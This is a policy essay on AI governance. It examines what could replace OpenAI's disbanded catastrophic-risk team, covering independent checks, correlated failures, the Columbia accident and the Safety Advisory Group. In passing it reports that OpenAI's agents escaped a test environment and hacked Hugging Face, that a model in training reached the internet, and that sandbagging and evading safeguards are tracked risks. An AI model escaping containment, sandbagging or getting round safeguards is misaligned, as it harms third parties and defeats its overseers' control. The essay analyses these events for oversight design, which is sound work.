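# What can replace an independent catastrophic-risk team at an AI developer

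## What a catastrophic-risk team does, and what changed at OpenAI in 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways of containing them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account on the technology site The Next Web. A day later the site added OpenAI's reply, which began, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest, but they differ on whether several people who each watch one kind of danger still make up a team.

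Catastrophic risk here means the risk that an AI model contributes to mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control. Companies that train the most capable models test for it before deployment, which can be internal, when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model, or external, when customers or the public get it. A catastrophic-risk team is a standing group inside the developer whose main job is to assess these risks across all domains and report on them before deployment. OpenAI set one up in 2023, but some developers have never had one.

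### Six functions

OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes the Preparedness team as staff who identify, forecast and quantify frontier capabilities and potential catastrophic risks. This description covers six jobs that different people could do, so anyone who wants to know what could replace the team has to consider each job separately.

1. Choosing which threats to test for. Someone has to decide that help with making a pathogen deserves a test, and then write a threat model: who would do the harm, by which steps, and at which step the AI would make a difference. If nobody lists a threat, nobody tests for it.
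2. Running or commissioning tests. The developer's staff measure what the model can do, or they bring in outsiders, known as red teamers, who try to make it do harm.
3. Combining results across domains. A biologist reads the biology results and a security engineer reads the cyber results. Someone has to read both and ask what the model could do with all its abilities at once.
4. Challenging the builders. People who have spent months training a model have reasons to think it is ready. A challenger asks what would show that it isn't.
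5. Recommending release or delay. Test scores have to become advice to a person with the authority to act on it.
6. Keeping a record. With the results and the reasoning on file, an investigator can check after an accident whether the warning signs were there, and the next model's testers have a baseline.

The list does not include designing safeguards. It makes sense to count that among the builders' duties, because a group that builds a safeguard and then judges whether it suffices is assessing its own work. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the traditional sequence as identifying, analysing and mitigating risks, and according to the Financial Times, the Preparedness team worked on mitigation too.

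### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's published rules show roughly where each function falls in a model's life. Take a large model that is about to begin training.

A catastrophic-risk team first chooses which threats to cover. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk, OpenAI sorted threats into two groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Tracked Categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, for which the company has established safety procedures. The Research Categories are dangers that OpenAI did not yet understand well or could not yet measure: a model replicating itself autonomously, getting round its safeguards, or deliberately underperforming in tests (sandbagging). In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI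 describes turning such dangers into risk scenarios and threat models, and defines systemic risk to include harm from developing and storing a model as well as from using it.

Testing has to start while the model is still in training, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model that reaches High capability needs safeguards before deployment. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, more than 100 external red teamers also had access for several months to snapshots of the model from different stages of training, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

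Next, OpenAI's own staff begin to use the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this as a separate stage, after research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and before release to customers, with alignment tests and close monitoring of the model's behaviour. Combining and challenging both matter a great deal at this stage. Suppose the cyber testers find that the model can exploit some software flaws, but too few to count as High. The self-improvement testers find that it can work unattended for a day, which is also below their threshold. Neither result would stop the model's use, but someone who saw both would have reason to ask whether a model running inside the company could get out of a sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

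A challenger would also want to know whether the testers had got the model's best performance out of it, since weak testing can make a model look safer than it is. Developers commit in writing to getting that performance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, lists this commitment as "full capability elicitation".

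Before release, the findings become a recommendation. At OpenAI, it goes through an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), to the company's leaders, who can approve or reject it. A board committee oversees their decisions. The Preparedness team could therefore warn the people able to stop a launch, but could not stop one itself.

The record should build up throughout, and OpenAI has recently argued for starting it earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company wrote that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

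### The three lines model

Banks and many other large firms assign duties like these using a standard framework, the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how it might work in an AI company. The first line makes the product and manages the risks that come with it. In a research laboratory, this line consists of the research leads and, above them, an executive such as the chief scientific officer. The second line provides expertise, drafts the rules, and monitors and challenges how the first line handles risk. Both lines are part of management. The third line, internal audit, is independent of management. It checks the work of the other two lines and reports directly to the board of directors, whose part-time members would otherwise depend on what the executives tell them.

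A catastrophic-risk team is mostly second line. Its members challenge the people who build the models, and both groups answer to the same management. To the extent that Preparedness designed safeguards, it also did first-line work.

Schuett did not think the second line had to be a separate team. He wrote that a research laboratory without a second line could create one or give the task to people in other teams. At big technology companies, he preferred widening an existing risk team to founding a new one for AI, because an extra team could blur who is responsible. In principle, the model allows OpenAI's arrangement of domain leads inside existing teams, but two other points in the article count against it. Schuett leaned against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, whose members rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He also wrote that when duties are split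 among several teams, two teams can each assume that the other is handling a risk, or a diffuse risk can be left with no owner.

The three lines model gives AI developers a useful way to set out duties, but it has had little testing. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75 per cent reported that their organisation followed the model, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence he did find concerned only internal audit. One example is a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, where managers of audited units perceived a larger decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics of the model's record in banking argue that second-line staff sit too close to the profit-makers and often lack the skill to challenge them, and that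 putting several people in charge leaves no one really in charge. As far as Schuett could tell from public information in 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the research laboratories had adopted the model.

### Three kinds of independence

Much of the argument about Preparedness turns on the word "independent", which people use for at least three different things.

One is the reporting line, which determines who can overrule the reviewer or decide on the reviewer's promotion. Internal audit does well here because it reports to the board. A second-line team does less well, especially if its reporting line meets the builders' low in the company. If both teams report to the same vice-president, that person settles their disagreements before anyone more senior hears of them.

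Money can also compromise a reviewer's independence. A reviewer who holds shares in the company gains from a successful launch, and one whose budget the builders control has a reason to agree with them. OpenAI advertised the post of Head of Preparedness at $550,000 a year plus equity, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, and the company is preparing for a stock-market flotation that could value it at up to $1 trillion. There is no evidence that pay swayed anyone's judgement in that post, but the person whose advice could delay a product owned, or stood to own, part of the company selling it. Outside reviewers who depend on a developer's fees have a similar conflict of interest.

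The last kind concerns evidence, where insiders have the advantage. They can query the model themselves, read the logs and talk to the engineer who ran the test. Schuett noted that outside auditors may lack context and that companies may not want to share sensitive information with them. But he also cited a warning from research on banks that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

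A strictly independent check needs people who do not answer to those building or selling the model, who can gather their own evidence, and who can get their findings to someone able to stop the deployment. Preparedness never fully met that standard. It was good at gathering evidence, but it had little financial independence and reported through management. The check that may have disappeared in July 2026 was therefore a partial one, and a substitute could be worse at gathering evidence but still have more independent funding and a better reporting line.

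### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team in October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety, in Britain. In its update for the summit, OpenAI wrote that the team would lead work on a framework for catastrophic risk, including the required research and monitoring, and would complement the existing Safety Systems team. Aleksander Madry, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Preparedness team. That December, OpenAI (2023) adopted a trial version of the framework, which set out the team's role and created the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

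Madry held the post only briefly. Mint reported that the company moved him to work on AI reasoning and that other researchers left the group soon afterwards.

Over the same years OpenAI closed three other groups. In May 2024 it closed the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Jan Leike, one of the team's founders, resigned that year and complained publicly that safety culture had slipped behind products. OpenAI next closed the AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most work). The third group was Mission Alignment, which OpenAI created in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven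 employees to other teams early in 2026. OpenAI gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist.

*OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, describes these closures and the end of Preparedness as one trajectory that is hard to attribute to organisational coincidence. That may be right about the company's priorities, but it is weaker as evidence about checks on new models. None of the three closed groups had the job of testing each model for catastrophic risk before release, which stayed with Preparedness.

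In the first half of 2026 OpenAI was still building up Preparedness. On 4 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Dylan Scandinaro would join from the rival developer Anthropic as Head of Preparedness and lead OpenAI's efforts against severe risks. In May OpenAI was offering up to $445,000 for a researcher on the team to study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, according to Business Standard's *AI firms brace for self-improving autonomous systems*.

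In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, whose work had included the preparedness evaluations, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) gives these details, which Wired had reported first, and describes the change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. According to the Financial Times, the Preparedness team ended in the last days of July.

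### What is agreed and what is disputed

The newspaper reported that OpenAI divided the team's responsibilities by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Adnkronos, citing the same report, added that Scandinaro stayed and turned to self-improving AI. The change was described as "streamlining", a term that Dent (2026) put in quotation marks in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring on the grounds that it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One of the newspaper's unnamed sources said staff were anxious that the company was not paying close enough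 attention.

OpenAI's spokesperson rejected the claim and said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, "our head of safety". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also carries this statement, word for word. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

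Both sides describe senior people who are each responsible for one domain, and Constantin treats this as undisputed. The two sides disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists around or above those people, and the public evidence does not settle the question. OpenAI's statement is on the record and names the executive in charge, which the company had not done before. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, but Scandinaro's reported move fits their account. Altman had made him responsible for severe risks in general in February, and by August he was reportedly responsible for only one of them. The move would also fit a team that still existed but had lost its overall head.

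Given the definition of a catastrophic-risk team, whether anyone's main job is to look across all the domains matters more than whether the team's name survives. The spokesperson named no one below Jain with that job. Jain could do it herself, in addition to her other duties as head of safety. The three domains in the statement are the framework's three Tracked Categories, and the spokesperson mentioned no leader for the Research Categories. Sandbagging is one of the Research Categories, and it would spoil the results of all three leads, since each relies on the model performing as well as it can in tests. OpenAI may well have someone working on sandbagging, but it has not said who.

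The first two of the six functions clearly have owners within each tracked domain. Combining has at most one visible owner. If the July arrangement still holds, challenging the builders has become harder to separate from building, because the domain leads report through Jain to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. Brockman's case for integration is worth considering here, because a safety lead inside the research organisation hears about problems early, and an executive who runs both sides can stop work without having to persuade another department. Glaese seemed to be doing so in August, when OpenAI was tightening its rules for training runs. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that people could not proceed with their workloads until the runs met the new requirements. This shows that an integrated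 structure can halt work after a public failure. It is less clear whether it would do so over a worrying test result that had drawn no publicity, with a launch date near, when the executive would have to weigh her own research schedule against the concerns of her own safety staff.

### Other developers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published policies on catastrophic risk. In a 2025 version of its comparison of such policies, METR found that developers commonly state when and how often they will test, under what conditions they would halt development, and that they intend to have both internal and external oversight. METR also stressed that each policy takes its own approach. The common elements do not include a standing team that looks across all domains. A developer could satisfy them all with a committee, or with a single responsible officer who draws on staff from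 elsewhere. The comparison covers written intentions, so it does not show who at those four companies held each of the six functions in 2026.

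## How the number of independent checks changes without a team

A model can go through half a dozen reviews before release and get only one independent check. A review is an independent check if the reviewers are separate from the people building or selling the model, have their own evidence, and can reach someone who can stop the deployment. Many reviews meet only one or two of these conditions. When a developer moves its catastrophic-risk specialists into the teams that build the models, the drop in the number of independent checks is a rough measure of what it loses.

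### Counting the reviews

Suppose a hypothetical developer is organised much as OpenAI was at the start of 2025 and also pays one outside tester. In its update for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) listed several groups besides the Preparedness team. Safety and alignment researchers worked to make the models robust and reliable. Platform safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored how customers used the models and passed on what they learned. The SAG, the executives and a board committee sat above these groups. The count excludes platform safety because most of its work starts after release.

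| Review before release | With a central team | With its members in development teams |
|---|---|---|
| Builders' own safety tests | Does not count: the testers answer to the builders | Does not count, for the same reason |
| Catastrophic-risk assessment | Counts on a lenient reading: own evidence and a separate manager, but the same executives at the top | Does not count: the assessors answer to the builders' manager |
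| Internal advisory group | Does not count: its members read other people's results | Does not count, and the internal results now all come from the builders' side |
| Executives' decision | Does not count: the executives sell the model | Does not count, for the same reason |
| Board committee | Does not count, unless it commissions tests of its own | Does not count, unless it commissions tests of its own |
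| Outside tester | Counts, if the finding reaches someone able to stop the release | Counts on the same condition |

On a strict reading of "independent", the reorganisation doesn't change the number of independent checks. The central team ultimately answered to executives who sell the model, so it never counted, and the outside tester is the only independent check before and after. On a more lenient reading, having a separate manager at a lower level is enough for a team to count, so the number falls from two to one.

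The lenient count is more useful here, because a shared manager can settle a dispute over a bad test result before anyone more senior hears of it. The paperwork may not show the difference, since the developer can still list six signed reviews after the move, even though four of them now rest on test results from a single part of the company.

### What another check is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much the number of independent checks matters. The figures are invented because no developer has published how often its reviews miss a danger.

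If each check misses a real danger 20 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, two checks both miss it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and three all miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. Going from two checks to one therefore makes a danger five times as likely to get through.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Two reviewers who read the same test report will tend to miss the same things. Weak tests, for example, will produce a report that reassures everyone who reads it. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for one fault that makes several checks fail together. Let *c* be the probability that such a fault is present, in which case every check misses the danger. When there is no such fault, each check misses independently with probability *q*. The probability that all *n* checks miss is then

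*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

If *c* = 0.1 and *q* = 1/9, a single check is exactly as good as before, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. A second check lowers the figure to only 11.1 per cent, and a third to 10.1 per cent. Adding more readers cannot lower it below 10 per cent, because one time in ten they are all reading a misleading report.

| Checks | Misses independent | One chance in ten of a shared fault |
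|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 11.1% |
| Three | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Two, plus an outsider with separate evidence | 0.8% | 2.2% |

The last row replaces the third reader with an outsider who runs separate tests, which the shared fault does not affect. The outsider also misses 20 per cent of dangers, so the share missed by everyone falls from 11.1 per cent with two readers to 2.2 per cent. Even an outsider who missed half of all dangers would cut it to 5.6 per cent, a bigger reduction than any number of extra people reading the original report could achieve. A developer with money for one more check should therefore spend it on separate tests.

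An outside assessor may bring less new evidence than it seems. When OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, it promised them model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, among other things, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI could approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they spoke to. The more the developer selects what an assessor sees, the closer the assessor comes to reviewing the same evidence as the other reviewers.

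A shared manager has the same effect in the formula as shared evidence. If one manager receives every finding and withholds bad news one time in ten, *c* is 0.1, however good and varied the tests are. So an outsider needs both separate data and a separate way to report findings to someone who can stop the deployment.

### Do separate people make separate mistakes?

Some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several people write the same program separately and deciding each answer by a vote among the versions, a method known as N-version programming. The expected safety gain depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

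Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email so that nobody picked up a hint in conversation. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same errors out of all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases.

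Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight failed. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

Working at different universities did not stop the students from making the same mistakes. Every shared fault that the researchers had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities, and about half of all the faults affected two or more programs. Four students compared angles by a method that works in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be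 harder for everybody, and that compilers and ordinary testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one person but leave the common ones. If something similar happens with AI models, the dangers that survive routine testing will be the ones that a second reviewer is also likely to miss.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded that the gain from extra versions could be smaller than theory predicts, not that extra versions were useless. Supporters of N-version programming objected to the paper, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Cost was always a major obstacle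 to the method, but according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models write programs so cheaply.

The ratio of ten to one should not be carried over to AI reviews, which are a very different kind of work, but the direction of the effect probably should. The students were forbidden to compare notes, whereas reviewers at one company share test tools, read the same papers and talk to each other. Reviewers at different organisations who use the same language model to do their reading would also share its errors.

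A developer also cannot easily measure how independent its own checks are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that where software has to be extremely reliable, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. The problem is worse for catastrophes caused by AI models, because there are so few cases to learn from. The value of *c* will therefore remain a matter of judgement, but a developer can look for the shared faults directly. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers work out how parts might fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make their designs varied.

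### When more checks mean less care

Adding a check can also change how people behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could reduce security, for three reasons. An extra guard can introduce a fault that defeats the whole system, for instance by secretly working for thieves. Guards can also become less vigilant because they expect their colleagues to be watching. And managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

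Builders who know that a catastrophic-risk team will test the model later may well test less themselves. Schuett similarly worries that when duties are split, each team assumes the other is handling a risk. If two independent checks each become careless enough to miss 45 per cent of dangers instead of 20, together they miss about 20 per cent, the same as one check did before.

There is less evidence on how often this happens. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simplified security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about shared faults. A simulation can show that a mechanism is internally consistent, but not how much real guards or engineers relax when someone else is on duty.

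### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

NASA's space shuttle programme is a well-documented case of checks that existed mainly on paper. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes a long chapter on why NASA's safety organisation did not catch the danger, and several of its findings bear on how many independent checks NASA actually had.

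NASA's safety staff depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding, which the board believed hampered their independence. The programme in effect bought safety services from NASA's centres, and its budget affected how much it could buy. The US General Accounting Office had criticised this kind of arrangement in 1990, but NASA had still not changed it thirteen years later.

At Johnson Space Center, one division chief held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. He ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters and also advised the shuttle programme's manager on safety, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. The organisation chart showed several checks, but the same person carried them out.

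NASA had also tried something close to dispersal when Kennedy Space Center broke up its central safety organisation and moved the staff into the directorate that prepared the shuttles for flight. The board found that this made the staff even more dependent on the programme and weakened oversight, and it feared that quality inspectors there would become too familiar with the work they inspected. Nobody in the programme's management was responsible for assessing risk across the whole shuttle. From 2001 the programme no longer required Boeing, the contractor that analysed hazards, to look beyond individual subsystems. An AI developer would have a similar gap if it had separate owners for biology and cybersecurity and nobody responsible for combining their results.

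After the foam strike, the reviewers also shared bad evidence. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was meant for. The team assessing the debris asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have proved it. Safety staff belonged to the debris team and to two other groups that handled the question during the flight, and the board described them as "largely silent". Having safety staff in three groups did not provide three checks, because none of those staff had the resources to produce a different answer.

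This evidence comes from one accident, studied in hindsight, at a government agency with a peculiar history. The board also compared NASA with organisations that had better records, including the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that verifies launches for the US Air Force and has no schedule or cost pressures of its own. The board reported that 2.9 per cent of launches under that system failed, against 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector, and credited the verification for much of the difference. This gives some support for independent checks, but the figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the comparison makes no allowance for differences between the rockets.

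The year before the accident, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation had suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any flight. The board thought this solution imperfect but agreed that an independent body needed the power to halt preparations. It recommended a separate engineering authority that would be funded by headquarters, have no responsibility for schedule or cost, and alone be able to waive technical requirements. Even before the reorganisation, OpenAI's Preparedness team did not have the power to stop a release.

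### The case for putting specialists with the builders

The same chapter partly supports the other side. The board complained that system safety engineering at NASA was separate from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence the shuttle's design. It warned that more layers of protection are not always the best choice, because they add complexity. It also praised the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, where the people in charge of technical requirements are also responsible for safety and cannot leave it to a separate office.

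Distance causes problems in an AI company too. A specialist who works beside the builders sees failed runs and odd results that never get into a report, and hears about planned changes while they are still easy to alter. A central reviewer who arrives near the end gets a finished report and a launch date, and by then a fix may mean weeks of retraining. In the arithmetic, a danger caught in the first week counts the same as one caught the day before release. Putting a named specialist inside the team also reduces the temptation to assume that somebody else is checking.

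To match two independent checks that each miss 20 per cent of dangers, a single merged check must miss no more than 4 per cent. It has to catch 96 dangers in a hundred, where each of the old checks caught 80. That is a large improvement to expect from seating the specialist with the builders. But if the two old checks already had a one-in-ten chance of a shared fault that made both miss a danger, together they missed 11.1 per cent, and the merged check only has to match that. Dispersing the central team therefore loses the least protection where the team was already relying on the builders' results, and the most where it was running its own tests.

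The 4 per cent target applies to the manager and the specialist combined. If the manager dismisses one sound warning in twenty, the merged check misses at least 5 per cent of dangers and fails the target, even if the specialist never makes a mistake. Executives could also overrule a central team, but only after a disagreement between two departments had reached them, which makes it harder to do quietly.

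Where people sit and whom they answer to are separate decisions, though people arguing over dispersal often conflate them. A developer could put its specialists beside the builders and still have their pay, promotion and budget decided elsewhere. The Columbia board recommended a similar arrangement for NASA, in which the safety office at headquarters would have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff. At OpenAI the safety and research reporting lines meet at one executive, so a developer that wanted the full benefit would have to keep them separate further up the hierarchy.

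### Before which deployment?

The reviews counted so far take place before a model goes to customers, but harm can occur even earlier. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The test involved an unreleased model, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A release review would have come too late to prevent the break-in, however many independent people took part.

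The incident is poor evidence against dispersal. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team weeks later, so the company still had a central team when its agents broke out. The lesson is about when checks happen. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and much of the checking came at a stage this model had not reached.

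Checks at different stages need different evidence. During training, the people in charge need to know whether a run is contained and whether it should continue. Before internal use, they have to decide what the model may access on the company's systems and who will monitor it, because internal use exposes the company itself. Release gives outsiders access, and some of them will try to misuse the model. A finding that a model refuses to help with a bioweapon is very relevant to release but almost irrelevant to whether the model might leave a test environment.

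By November 2026, OpenAI had described a safety review before a model moves to each next stage, and no longer thought it safe to rely on sandboxes alone. Staff may take the resulting decisions to the SAG but, as the policy is worded, don't have to. Together with the safety documentation OpenAI proposed in September for training runs, this would add reviews at the right stages, but whether they are independent checks depends on who carries them out.

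Another made-up example shows why the stage at which checks happen matters so much. Suppose 30 per cent of serious dangers would cause harm during training or testing, and the rest only after release. A developer that runs all three of its independent checks just before release catches none of the early dangers and nearly all of the late ones, so about 31 per cent get through. If it moves one check to the start of testing, that check misses 20 per cent of the early dangers and the remaining two miss 4 per cent of the late ones, so only about 9 per cent get through. Nobody knows the true share of early dangers. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported, but that figure does not separate out incidents involving models still in training or testing.

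Checks on training also have to be fast. After the incident, OpenAI built a system that monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and tested it by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is a weak test because the people who built the system already knew what had happened. A real incident in September is more informative, although OpenAI is the source for both results. A model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began looking at the alert three minutes later.

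This monitoring is not an independent check, since the company's own people run it. It also has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so there will be pressure to trim it when computing is scarce. But no committee or outside assessor could have read the evidence, met and reached a decision in the 30 hours available in July. Before a run begins, independent reviewers can instead test whether the monitoring detects an escape they have staged, and find out who is on duty overnight with the authority to stop the run.

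## Safety committees, safety cases and internal audit

A developer that has spread its risk specialists across other teams still has to decide whether each model is safe enough. OpenAI sends test results to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of senior staff. It has also begun writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Listed companies and banks normally have internal auditors, but most AI developers' published policies don't commit to using them. Committees, safety cases and auditors could each take over some of a catastrophic-risk team's work, but they all depend on someone else testing the model well.

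### The Safety Advisory Group

The SAG works under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI issued in April 2025. Constantin reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because the framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by 4 December 2026, so the 2025 rules still formally apply. They cover severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

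Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is good at hacking. Staff first run automated tests, with pass marks fixed in advance, on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and put the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG. Since the changes of July 2026, the cybersecurity lead's staff have presumably done this work. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. Deep dives give the SAG some independence because its members can ask for evidence that the domain lead did not offer, though they first have to notice that something is missing from the report.

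If the model has reached the High threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each one, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, the SAG should try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Companies understandably want this from an advisory committee, but it makes it harder for a member to argue for delaying the whole launch.

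OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the SAG's advice, accept the remaining risk, or decide without the committee. It also appoints the committee's members and its chair, who has the final say within the SAG. Members serve for one year, and Leadership chooses whether to reappoint them. A member who opposed a popular launch could therefore be off the committee within months without anyone having to give a reason, though there is no public evidence that this has happened. The board can reverse Leadership's decisions, so its oversight matters a great deal.

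The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the SAG. That would turn the committee's advice into a veto. A veto would help when the members and the executives disagree, but it would also give executives more reason to appoint members who won't use it. It would be worth little unless somebody else, such as the board, chose the members.

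OpenAI also promises to document the reports that reach the SAG, along with the committee's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, without highly sensitive details. An executive who overrules the SAG therefore leaves a record that hundreds of colleagues could find, which may deter executives more than any of the committee's formal powers.

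It has become less clear which decisions the SAG sees. Under the 2025 framework, it receives a Capabilities Report for every covered model. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the SAG. This may be because the newer text also covers research and internal use, where staff make many decisions too small to take to a committee. In that case, the old rule would still hold for releases. But the sentence could equally mean that review has become optional. The wording is similarly loose in the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, where the SAG's recommendations inform the decision to accept a risk "as available and appropriate". OpenAI should specify in the rewritten Preparedness Framework which decisions cannot go ahead until the SAG has seen them.

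### Astra and the missing standard

The process faced its hardest test so far with Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release in late summer 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The tests dated from the previous few days, and the company had reached its conclusion only the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). An outside body is unlikely to act that quickly. After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level, according to its *Path to Astra*.

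The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework does not define those safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it had not done so when Astra did. OpenAI paused a good deal of work and announced stronger safeguards along with the September finding. But it had to decide what was safe enough while a particular model was waiting for release, so the people setting the standard knew how each extra requirement would affect that release. A rule written a year earlier would have spared them that pressure.

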